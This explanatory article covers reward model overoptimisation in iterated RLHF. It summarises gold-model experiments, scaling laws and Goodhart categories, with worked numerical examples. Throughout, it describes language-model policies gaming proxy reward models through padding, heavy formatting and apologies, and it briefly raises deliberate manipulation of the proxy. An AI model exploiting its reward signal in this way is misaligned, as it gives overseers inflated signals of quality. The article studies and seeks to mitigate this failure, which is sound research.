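# Reward model overoptimisation in iterated RLHF

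## How reward models are trained, optimised against and retrained

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for fitting large language models to human preferences. People compare pairs of answers from a language model. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so some of its scores are wrong. A language model trained against it for long enough can therefore drift towards answers that score well but that people do not want, which is called reward model overoptimisation. Iterated RLHF, a common remedy, repeats the process. People compare the language model's current answers, and developers retrain the reward model on the new comparisons and then train the language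 model again.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* as the first comprehensive study of how overoptimisation develops over such repetitions. Their language model has 410 million parameters, which is small by commercial standards, but their experiments include every step of the procedure.

### One prompt through one round

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Here the policy is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Wolf and colleagues used the 10,000 SFT examples in AlpacaFarm, a public dataset of instructions. The first round starts from the resulting model, the SFT policy.

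One of Wolf and colleagues' example prompts asks the model to sort a chair, a knife and a fork into furniture and kitchen items. The SFT policy samples two responses. Response A might sort all three correctly while response B puts the fork with the furniture, so a labeller who reads both prefers A. The prompt, the two responses and the label make one row of the preference dataset. Wolf and colleagues collected such rows for 1,000 instructions per round.

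The proxy reward model, so called because its score stands in for a human judgement, learns from these rows. It is usually a language model itself. For example, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) took small language models and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the score.

To connect scores with labels, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of the two responses, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

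P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability that A is preferred is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, and a single score means little by itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifts each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averages zero, and then compares the models.

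Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual label. If the model gave A a probability of 0.73, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller chose A and −log 0.27, or 1.31, when the labeller chose B. Each training step pushes the score of the preferred response up relative to the other. The size of the gradient on the score difference is one minus the probability given to the actual label, which is 0.27 if the labeller chose A and 0.73 if the labeller chose B. The loss depends on which response was preferred but not on why. If the correct answers in the dataset are also the longer ones, a rule that scores length fits the labels as well as a rule that scores correctness.

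Policy optimisation needs no further labels. The policy writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for this, adjusts the policy. The quantity that PPO maximises has two parts:

reward = R(prompt, response) − β × log( π(response) / π_ref(response) ).

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities of the response under the current policy and the reference policy, which in a single round is the SFT policy. If the current policy is 148 times as likely as the reference policy to write a given response, log(π/π_ref) for that response is about 5. The average of this logarithm over the current policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's.

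The coefficient β sets how much the penalty subtracts from the reward for a given divergence. At a β of 0.01, one of the values Coste and colleagues tried, a divergence of 100 nats reduces the reward by one point. Wolf and colleagues set β to 0.0001, at which even 200 nats reduce it by only 0.02, so the penalty barely constrains the policy in their runs.

PPO changes the policy in small steps. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) outlines it, the policy samples responses, the reward model and the KL penalty supply the reward, and PPO updates the policy under a "clipped" objective. PPO estimates how much reward to expect, then makes responses that beat the estimate more probable and the others less probable. Clipping removes the incentive to change the probability of a token (a word or part of one) by more than a set fraction in one update. Wolf and colleagues set that fraction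 to 20 per cent. The policy can still change a lot over the 6,000 PPO steps of one of their rounds, and only the KL penalty discourages a large total change.

### How a high score comes apart from quality

According to Coste and colleagues, training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the proxy score (the score that model gives), while the true score (quality as people would judge it) rises at first and then often starts to fall. Overoptimisation is the stretch in which further optimisation raises the proxy score while the true score stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

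Suppose a reward model scores quality perfectly but adds 0.01 for every word. A correct ten-word answer to the furniture question has a true value of 2, and the same answer with 200 words of padding has a true value of 1. The reward model gives the short answer 2.1 and the padded one 3.1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it predicts that a labeller will prefer the padded answer with probability 0.73, but the true values give a probability of only 0.27. PPO trains the policy on the reward model's scores, so the policy learns to pad its answers.

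Biases of this sort can come from biased labels. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that annotators may unknowingly mistake longer answers for more thorough ones, and the reward model then learns this association. Biases can also arise when the labels are sound. Gao and colleagues imagine a dataset in which longer answers really are always better. The reward model learns that longer is always better, and optimisation then pushes the policy to produce answers of lengths not found in the dataset, where the rule no longer holds. This second route matters most for iterated RLHF, because the reward model is trained on responses from the SFT policy and, as PPO changes the policy, must score responses unlike any in its training data.

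In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that most of the gain in reward from RLHF came from longer responses in the three settings they examined. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the SFT models. Either the longer answers were somewhat better, or the evaluation shared some of the reward model's bias towards length.

Formatting can also raise a reward model's scores. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined policies after 600 steps of reinforcement learning. An average response contained about 16 headers and bold phrases and about as many list markers. When they deleted all of this formatting and nothing else, the proxy reward model's score fell by almost half a standard deviation. The proxy rated these policies about 0.7 standard deviations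 higher than two stronger reward models did. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes another reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies.

### A gold reward model in place of labellers

Measuring overoptimisation requires the true score at many points during training, which is expensive to get from human labellers. Gao and colleagues point out that estimating people's overall preferences accurately takes many labels, that the effects are often small, and that fitting a curve requires many measurements. They therefore replaced the labellers with a gold reward model, a larger fixed model whose scores count as the truth. The gold model labels the pairs, a smaller proxy learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the proxy without access to the gold scores.

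Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies between 3 million and 3 billion. They deliberately made the proxies smaller because human preferences are presumably too complex for a reward model to capture in full, and a small proxy has a similar difficulty imitating a large gold model. Wolf and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model from AlpacaFarm and started their proxies from language models of 70 and 160 million parameters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since applied the method to larger models, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

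Gold labels can be less noisy than human ones. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, whereas human annotators typically agree with each other only 60 to 75 per cent of the time. Coste and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with a quarter of the labels reversed at random. Aouad and colleagues drew some of their labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which made errors more likely when the two responses had close gold scores. About a third of those labels differed from the noiseless version.

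The main benefit of a gold reward model is that researchers can get the true score for any response at any time. A developer who relies on human labellers has to pay for new comparisons to learn whether quality rose along with the proxy score. Wolf and colleagues used both models to score the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 PPO steps, or 20 times per round. Plotting both scores against KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, shows where the gold score peaks, how steeply it falls afterwards and how wide the gap between the two scores becomes. Gao and colleagues fitted scaling laws to such curves, which are equations that predict the gold score from that distance.

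The gold model is itself a learned model that makes errors, so a fall in its score is only indirect evidence that people would rate the outputs lower. Gao and colleagues note that the simulation leaves out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what people want, and that reward models may resemble each other more than they resemble people. If the gold model and the proxy both reward padding, for example, the experiment will miss overoptimisation that a human reader would notice.

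### The loop and its three choices

Iterated RLHF retrains the reward model on the policy's new responses, which are unfamiliar to it. If PPO has taught the policy to pad its answers, the new pairs will contain padded answers, labellers can mark them down, and the next reward model can learn that length beyond some point is worthless. Developers of commercial models already run such rounds with human labellers. Retraining this way also makes the policy the source of the reward model's training data, so each model's training depends on the other. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this coupling makes the process hard to analyse.

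The version that Wolf and colleagues formalised starts with the SFT policy and a base checkpoint for the reward models. They ran it for four rounds. In round k:

1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the policy that round k−1 produced. In round 1 this is the SFT policy.
2. Label each pair with the gold reward model, or outside a simulation with human labellers.
3. Build a training set from the preferences of rounds 1 to k. (Choice of preference data.)
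4. Train a new proxy reward model on that set, from the same base checkpoint in every round.
5. Form a reward function from the proxy reward models of rounds 1 to k. (Choice of reward function.)
6. Set the policy's starting parameters. (Choice of starting policy.)
7. Optimise the policy against the reward function with PPO. The result is the policy of round k.

Round 1 is ordinary RLHF, since there is nothing yet to combine. From round 2 onwards, steps 3, 5 and 6 can be done in the following ways.

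| Choice | Option | What it means in round k |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest data only | The reward model trains on the newest preferences |
| Preference data | All data | The reward model trains on every round's preferences |
| Preference data | Equal sample | The reward model trains on a fixed-size mixture with equal shares from all rounds |
| Reward function | Latest reward model | PPO maximises the newest proxy's score |
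| Reward function | Mean ensemble | PPO maximises the average score of all k proxies |
| Reward function | Worst-case ensemble | PPO maximises the lowest score among the k proxies |
| Reward function | Weight average | PPO maximises the score of one model whose parameters are the average of all k proxies' parameters |
| Starting policy | Restart from SFT | The policy begins again as the SFT policy |
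| Starting policy | Continue from the last policy | The policy begins where round k−1 ended |
| Starting policy | Interpolated start (LITI) | The policy begins from a weighted average of the parameters at the start and end of round k−1 |

The options differ in how much compute they need. If each round adds 1,000 new pairs, the all-data training set holds 4,000 pairs by round four, while the equal sample stays at 1,000, with 250 from each round. During PPO, an ensemble has to run all k proxies on every response, while a weight average runs only one model.

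LITI stands for linear interpolation towards initialisation. Its rule is

start of round k = (1 − η) × start of round k−1 + η × end of round k−1,

where η lies between 0 and 1. At η = 1 the policy simply continues from where it ended, and at η = 0 it would never leave the SFT policy, so the interpolated start covers the ground between the other two options.

The starting policy can also affect which policy the KL penalty is measured from. Under the interpolated start, Wolf and colleagues used each round's starting policy as that round's reference. Gauthier and colleagues assume a fixed base model in their theory but note that practical algorithms can measure the penalty from the previous round's policy. If the reference changes each round, the policy can stay close to it in every round and still end up far from the SFT policy.

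## Overoptimisation of a fixed reward model and what it predicts for repeated rounds

Developers had often seen the true score rise and then fall during optimisation against a fixed reward model, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this closely enough to write equations for the curve. They also used the equations to predict what repeated rounds of RLHF would achieve. They did not test that prediction, and listed repeated rounds as future work.

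### Two laws for the true score

The experiments used GPT-3 models of various sizes. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team kept 10,000 of these pairs for validation and trained the proxies on up to 90,000. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs.

They optimised against each proxy using either reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, or best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the response with the highest proxy score becomes the answer, so a larger n means stronger optimisation.

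Gao and colleagues compared both methods on one scale, the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n sampling, this equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. For PPO, it must be measured during training. The laws use its square root, d = √KL, as the distance. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had already reported that reward grows roughly linearly with √KL. A small change to a policy alters the expected reward in proportion to the size of the change and the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size, so reward rises with the square root of KL.

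If R is the gold score relative to the initial policy's, the two laws are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d).

The constants a and b come from fitting the curves, and they differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, a sets how fast the true score rises, and b sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain.

To find the peak under reinforcement learning, set the slope of R to zero. The slope is a − b log d − b, so at the peak log d = a/b − 1, and the peak lies at

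d* = exp(a/b − 1).

At that distance the bracket in the law equals b, so the height of the peak is b d*. (The best-of-n curve is a parabola, with its peak at a/(2b) and a height of a²/(4b).)

With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.3, the true score peaks at 3.1 at a distance of d* = 10.3, a KL divergence of about 106 nats. The score falls to 2.0 at a distance of 20, returns to the initial policy's score of zero at 28, and reaches −4.3 at 40. Under the reinforcement learning law, the score returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance, whatever the values of a and b.

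The best-of-n law has better evidence than the reinforcement learning law. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it fitted the new points when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the early part of each curve and checked the fit against the later part, but they had already seen the later part when they chose the formula. The reinforcement learning law also cannot be right very close to the start, since its slope at d = 0 is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but that version extrapolated much worse. Gao and colleagues never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

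The reinforcement learning law has held up to some extent outside its original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

KL divergence from the initial policy is comparable only within one optimisation method. The gold score rose and then fell over a much larger range of KL divergence with PPO than with best-of-n sampling. A policy can also change in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak.

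### What moves the peak

Larger reward models can be optimised further before the true reward starts to fall. With the policy and the data held constant, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of a fit all proxy sizes. The peak depends exponentially on a/b, so a modest fall in b changes it substantially. In the example above, lowering b from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 10.3 to 20.1 and raises its height from 3.1 to 5.0.

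More preference data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, although a and b changed less regularly with data than with model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. Larger models needed about as many comparisons as small ones to pass this threshold. This contradicted some of the team's internal findings, so it may be specific to this set-up.

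Training on new comparisons lowered the reward model's validation loss more than repeating the same ones. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, with no change in the gold score after optimisation. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced the loss to 0.655.

Over repeated rounds, the all-data training set of Wolf and colleagues grew from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons, which spans the range where the GPT-3 reward models began to learn. Wolf and colleagues used different models and training settings, so their threshold may well be different. Still, part of any improvement over rounds could come from having more comparisons of any kind, rather than from having comparisons of the latest policy's responses.

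Aouad and colleagues have since found a more regular relation between data and the peak. In their experiments the best achievable gold score grew in a straight line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, from 600 up to 300,000. This is very slow growth: √log M rises by only about a tenth when M goes from 1,000 to 4,000. They also proved, for a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, that the gain in true score can be at most

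σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of distance and data runs out first sets the limit, so the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the data. For their smallest proxy, plain log M fitted the results almost as well as √log M. They tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, and trained no policies.

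Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that policy size had little effect on overoptimisation. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is surprising, since a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's errors sooner, but two sizes are limited evidence.

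At a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score but did not change its true (gold) score. The penalty only made the policy settle at a lower KL divergence, which the developers could also have achieved by stopping early. Penalised runs take many more steps to reach the same KL divergence, and the extra steps may go into exploiting the proxy. This explanation was offered as a guess in reply to readers' questions under the online summary by leogao, one of the paper's authors. The team had seen the same behaviour in other environments, but also some evidence that it disappears with other training settings, and they trusted this result less than the rest of the paper.

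### Noise and unfamiliar responses

The laws describe how the true score falls but not why. To explain the fall, Gao and colleagues used an existing classification of the ways Goodhart's law can operate. Two of its categories matter most here.

Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed around zero. If a response has proxy score c, its expected true quality is

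c × Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) ).

If quality has a variance of 3 and the error a variance of 1, a response with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true quality of 3, and one with a proxy score of 8 has an expected true quality of 6. High proxy scores overestimate true quality on average because they partly reflect error. But expected true quality still rises with the proxy score, so this kind of noise can make the gains from optimisation smaller than the proxy score suggests but can never make optimisation harmful.

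Gao and colleagues proved the formula for normally distributed quality with an independent, normally distributed error. They also proved that it holds approximately when the independent error is instead confined to a very small range. Their gold scores did fall, so either the errors broke these assumptions or something other than noise was involved.

Independent noise can produce a fall in true quality if it has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. A very high score is then most likely the result of one enormous error, and is almost no evidence of quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when only responses above a threshold proxy score are kept and the threshold is raised. With independent, light-tailed errors and no upper limit on quality, the average true quality of the remaining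 responses grows without limit. With sufficiently heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average for all responses. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly found that normally distributed errors did little harm, while errors with a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal made the proxy and the goal negatively correlated among the top scorers.

There are two reasons to doubt that heavy-tailed noise explains the curves in RLHF. First, an independent error is as likely to help a good response as a bad one, so selecting for high scores cannot push average quality below where it started, whereas the reinforcement learning law allows it to fall below that level. Second, Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two openly available reward models were mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed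 too. They also think the errors are probably not independent of quality in practice, and their guarantee of good outcomes requires that independence.

The other category is extremal Goodhart. The reward model is accurate on responses like those in its training data, but optimisation moves the policy towards different responses, on which the reward model is less accurate. The earlier reward model that learns "longer is always better" is an example. Here more optimisation does make the responses worse, and they can become worse than the initial policy's.

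Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the falling gold scores. On their reading, b mostly measures extremal Goodhart, and the difference between a and the slope of the proxy score measures regressional Goodhart. The steady fall in b as reward models get larger would then mean that larger models score unfamiliar responses more accurately. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, for example by checking how the proxy's errors were distributed at each distance.

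The division between a and b is also not entirely clean. One reader of leogao's summary doubted that the effects separate so neatly, and the reply was that only some cases of regressional Goodhart do and that "the rest is a bit blurry". In the reinforcement learning law, the division depends on the unit of KL. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats makes every distance about a fifth larger. The curve stays the same, but rewriting the law in the new units moves some of b into a, which changes the amount attributed to regressional Goodhart.

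The remaining two categories are causal Goodhart, where a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, and adversarial Goodhart, where the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. In these experiments, causal Goodhart would look like regressional Goodhart. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, and warned that the laws might break down for systems capable of it.

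### Why more data from the SFT policy may not help

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that even unlimited comparison data collected before training would not solve the problem of unfamiliar responses if it all came from the SFT policy.

The argument assumes only that the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. The best-fitting parameters then depend on which responses the training data contains. If θ° is the best fit to the SFT policy's responses and θ* is the best fit to the current policy's responses, then by definition θ° cannot have a lower loss than θ* on the current policy's responses. The two losses are guaranteed to be equal only while the current policy is still the SFT policy, which is typically true only for the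 first update. More comparisons of SFT responses bring the reward model closer to θ°, which is generally the wrong target from the second update onwards.

For example, suppose an answer of L hundred words has true quality 4L − L², so that 200 words is ideal, and the reward model can only represent straight lines. The SFT policy writes answers of 50 to 150 words. Over that range quality rises from 1.75 to 3.75, and the best straight line has a slope of plus two points per hundred words. Training against this reward model pushes the policy towards longer answers. Once the answers are 250 to 350 words long, quality falls from 3.75 to 1.75 over the range, and the best straight line has a slope of minus two. A few hundred comparisons between these longer answers would make the reward model's slope negative, whereas a million more between short answers would leave it at plus two.

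A reward model that could represent the curve would not have this problem, at least with unlimited data, because it could infer the whole curve from the short answers. The argument therefore depends on misspecification, but any real model of human preferences is presumably misspecified, and the gold-model experiments introduce it by making the proxies smaller than the gold model. The argument establishes that θ° is no better than θ* on the current policy's responses, but not that the difference is large enough to make the true score fall.

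Ackermann and colleagues consider collecting new human comparisons, as iterated RLHF does, a slow and expensive way to get closer to θ*. They propose reweighting the old comparisons instead.

### The prediction for k rounds

Gao and colleagues extended the reinforcement learning law to repeated rounds. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k rounds of equal length, with a newly trained reward model in each. One round covers d/k, and by the law it adds

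(d/k) × (a − b log(d/k))

to the true score. Multiplying by k, and using log(d/k) = log d − log k, gives the score after all k rounds:

R = d(a − b log d + b log k).

The first two terms in the bracket are the law for a single round. Repetition adds b d log k because the law is steepest near the start of a round and flattens later, so several short rounds gain more than one long one. Since the extra term contains b and not a, Gao and colleagues concluded that new reward models reduce extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart.

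With a = 1, b = 0.3 and d = 10.3, one round gives a score of 3.1. Splitting the same distance into more rounds raises the score, but by less each time. The second round adds 2.1, the third 1.3 and the fourth 0.9.

The gains from extra rounds diminish, however, only because the total distance is fixed, so each extra round shortens all the others. If every round could instead continue to its own peak, each would cover d* and add b d*. The score after k rounds would then be k b d*, with the fourth round adding as much as the first.

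| Rounds | Score if the total distance stays at 10.3 | Score if every round travels 10.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 12.4 |

Whether the formula predicts diminishing returns therefore depends on what the developer holds constant. The middle column applies to a developer who wants the final policy to stay within a certain distance of the SFT policy. Wolf and colleagues gave every round a full 6,000 PPO steps, which is closer to the last column. If gains shrink in experiments like theirs, the cause must be a failure of the formula's assumptions, not its logarithm.

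One assumption is that a and b are the same in every round, meaning that each new reward model is as accurate around the current policy as the first one was around the SFT policy, and that there is always as much left to gain. If the reward model trains on all the data so far, b should fall as the data accumulates, and later rounds should do better than the formula predicts. But later rounds could also do worse than predicted, because the 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher score and gained less, and the same may be true of a policy that earlier rounds have already improved. The entropy of a policy's outputs also tends to fall during training, according to a reply under leogao's summary, so two responses from a late policy may be so similar that comparing them does little to improve the reward model.

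Aouad and colleagues' bound gives another reason to doubt linear growth. If extra rounds only supplied more comparisons, the achievable true score would grow no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Linear growth would have to come from choosing the comparisons well, by always taking them from the latest policy. The proof does not cover that case because it assumes that pairs are chosen without information about their quality, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to later work.

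The other assumption is that distances add up, so that two rounds of distance 5 take the policy to a distance of 10. Gao and colleagues based this on their PPO runs without a KL penalty, where the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root grew steadily. But each of those runs used a single reward model, which pushed the policy in a consistent direction. A retrained reward model may penalise the padding that its predecessor encouraged, and the policy then moves partly back towards the SFT policy and ends up closer to it than the sum implies. If the distances do add up, four rounds of 10.3 make a distance of 41, which is a KL divergence of about 1,700 nats, or sixteen times that of one round.

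The formula must also fail when k is large. For a fixed total distance, it predicts that the score improves without limit as the rounds get shorter. This prediction comes entirely from the infinite slope at d = 0, where the law is known to be wrong. With log(1 + d) in place of log d, the score could never exceed a × d, which is 10.3 in the example, however many rounds there were. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula holds only up to some number of rounds, which they do not know.

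The formula adds up the distances of the rounds, so it applies only if each round starts from the policy the previous round produced. Wolf and colleagues did this in some of their runs, and the policy's KL divergence from the SFT policy compounded. If every round restarts from the SFT policy, the final policy's distance from it is only that of the last round. With a and b constant, the policy then scores 3.1 after four rounds, the same as after one. Restarting can improve the true score only if the later reward models are better than the first, and the formula assumes they are not. In the example, b would have to fall from 0.3 to 0.25 for a restarted policy to reach 5.0, which is a little less than the score for two rounds in the table.

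## How the gap between learned and true reward changes over four rounds

Wolf and colleagues used a baseline that restarted every round from the SFT policy and trained each round's reward model on all the data collected so far. The later reward models were better than the first. Over four rounds, the proxy and gold scores moved closer together, and the policy reached higher gold scores. But the gains shrank in the later rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in the fourth.

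### The AlpacaFarm experiment

The experiment extends the single-round set-up of Coste and colleagues, whose 70-million-parameter checkpoint is the starting point for the smaller proxies. The policy and the larger proxies start from Pythia models, which are openly available language models. The gold model is 100 times the size of the smaller proxies and 44 times the size of the larger ones. AlpacaFarm divides its 52,000 instructions into four parts, each with its own use.

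| Part of AlpacaFarm | Instructions | Use in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10,000 | Example answers for training the SFT policy |
| Preference | 20,000 | Source of the 1,000 instructions for each round's comparisons |
| Unlabelled | 20,000 | Prompts for PPO |
| Validation | 2,000 | Prompts on which both reward models score the policy |

Each proxy reward model trains for five passes over its training set in batches of 32 comparisons. This takes about 156 updates in round one and 625 in round four, so the later models train for longer as well as on more data.

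A developer would normally use a KL coefficient above 0.0001 or stop before 6,000 PPO steps, but the experiment needs policies that move far enough to overoptimise.

Wolf and colleagues ran eight random seeds per configuration, except for the latest-data-only option with a restart from SFT, which had four because of limited compute. One seed takes about 35 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor, and scoring its outputs with the gold model takes another 18, so eight seeds need more than 400 processor-hours. They chose a 410-million-parameter policy partly to reduce this computing time. They also cite Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size matters little, but extending that finding to a smaller policy and to repeated rounds is an assumption.

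Wolf and colleagues draw each round's curve by pooling the measurements from all seeds, grouping them by KL divergence from the SFT policy and averaging the gold scores in each group. The average at 200 nats, at the far end of the curve, includes only the runs that moved that far, and these may not be typical.

### From the first round to the fourth

In the first round, the gold score collapsed, falling below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at high KL divergences under every option for combining preference data. Under Gao and colleagues' convention, where zero is the initial policy's average score, a negative score would mean that reinforcement learning had made the policy worse.

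The reinforcement learning law gives a rough estimate of where the first round should have stopped. Under the law, the true score returns to zero at e times the distance at which it peaks. Distance is the square root of the KL divergence, so the KL divergence at that point is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. If the score crossed zero at 200 nats, it peaked at about 27 nats. If distance also grew steadily with the number of steps, the policy passed its peak after 1/e, or 37 per cent, of the steps it took to reach 200 nats. The remaining steps would have raised the proxy score while lowering the true score. The estimate assumes that the law holds for these smaller models and that a score of zero means the same thing here as it does in the law.

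The best gold score at a given KL divergence rose with each round, which Wolf and colleagues describe as an advance of the Pareto front between reward and KL. Every policy started from the same SFT policy, so their distances from it are comparable, and the later policies did not score higher merely because they had moved further.

The gap between the proxy and gold scores also narrowed, and in the baseline runs the gold score rose as well. The gap can narrow without the policy improving. For example, if the proxy score falls from 5 to 2 while the gold score stays at 1, the gap shrinks from 4 to 1, but the answers are no better. Even then, the developer has a more accurate measure of quality, which helps in deciding when to stop.

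This is probably because the gold model could penalise padding and similar faults once they appeared in the new pairs. But both responses in a pair come from the same policy, so no label directly compares a padded answer from the trained policy with a short one from the SFT policy. The reward model has to infer which is better from patterns within each set of pairs, which may be one reason the correction is incomplete.

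The growing number of comparisons cannot fully explain the improvement. Reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse at high KL divergences, although their policies scored lower than those in the all-data runs.

The gold score trends upward across rounds in some versions of the loop, including the baseline, but not all. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score did not exceed zero in the third and fourth rounds. This contradicts Wolf and colleagues' statement that the final round consistently outperformed the earlier ones for all methods.

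### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Two reward models can give the same average score and still disagree about individual responses. Disagreement about the highest-scoring responses matters most, because PPO makes those responses more likely. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

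"Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF" first standardises each reward model's scores to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. This removes differences in scale and offset, which don't affect how a model ranks policies. If one model's scores are always three times another's plus five, the two rank all policies in the same order, and standardisation makes their scores identical.

The squared MMD between the two sets of standardised scores is

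MMD² = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2 E[k(r, s)].

Here r and r′ are independent draws from the gold scores, s and s′ are independent draws from the proxy scores, E is the average over such draws, and k measures how similar two scores are. Wolf and colleagues used the squared exponential kernel,

k(a, b) = exp( −(a − b)² / (2ℓ²) ),

which equals 1 when the scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by ℓ. If the two distributions are identical, scores from different models are on average as similar as scores from the same model, and the MMD is zero.

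For example, suppose the gold score is +1 for half of the responses and −1 for the other half. The proxy gives 3 to a tenth of the responses and −1/3 to the rest. Both sets of scores have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so comparing means and variances shows no difference. With ℓ = 1, however, MMD² is 0.28, because the proxy's distribution has a different shape, with a small group of very high scores. PPO would push the policy towards that group.

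In the baseline runs, the MMD was low while the policy's outputs resembled the reward model's training data. It rose again at high KL divergences in every round, most rapidly in the first. The two models' average scores were closer together in the later rounds, but their score distributions still separated once the policy had moved far enough.

This still happened in round four, even though the training data included responses from three earlier trained or partly trained stages of the loop. KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved but not in which direction. If retraining removes the reward for padding, the policy might move the same distance towards excessive formatting, where the reward model has few examples. This explanation fits the result, but the MMD alone cannot confirm it.

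The rise also hints at the kind of error that remained. Suppose again that true quality is normally distributed with variance 3, and that the proxy adds an independent normal error with variance 1. The proxy scores are then normal with variance 4. After standardisation, both distributions are normal with variance 1, so the MMD is zero and does not detect this simple kind of regressional Goodhart. A rise at high KL divergences therefore suggests extremal Goodhart, although noise with another distribution could also cause a rise. If this reading is right, four rounds reduced extremal Goodhart, as Gao and colleagues predicted, but did not remove it.

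A low MMD is weak evidence that a reward model is good. Suppose that the gold score is +1 or −1 equally often and that the proxy always gives the opposite score. Both distributions are half +1 and half −1, so the MMD is zero. Yet the proxy misorders every pair of responses with different gold scores, and a policy trained against it would learn to write the worst answers. The MMD doesn't reflect this because it compares the overall distributions of scores, not the scores given to each response. The correlation between the two models' scores would be −1, and computing it needs no further labels because both models score the same validation responses.

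Standardisation can hide errors too. Suppose every response becomes more padded during training, so all proxy scores rise by 3 and all gold scores fall by 1. Standardising the scores separately at each checkpoint removes both shifts, so the MMD does not change. The plot of average scores would show this overoptimisation, though.

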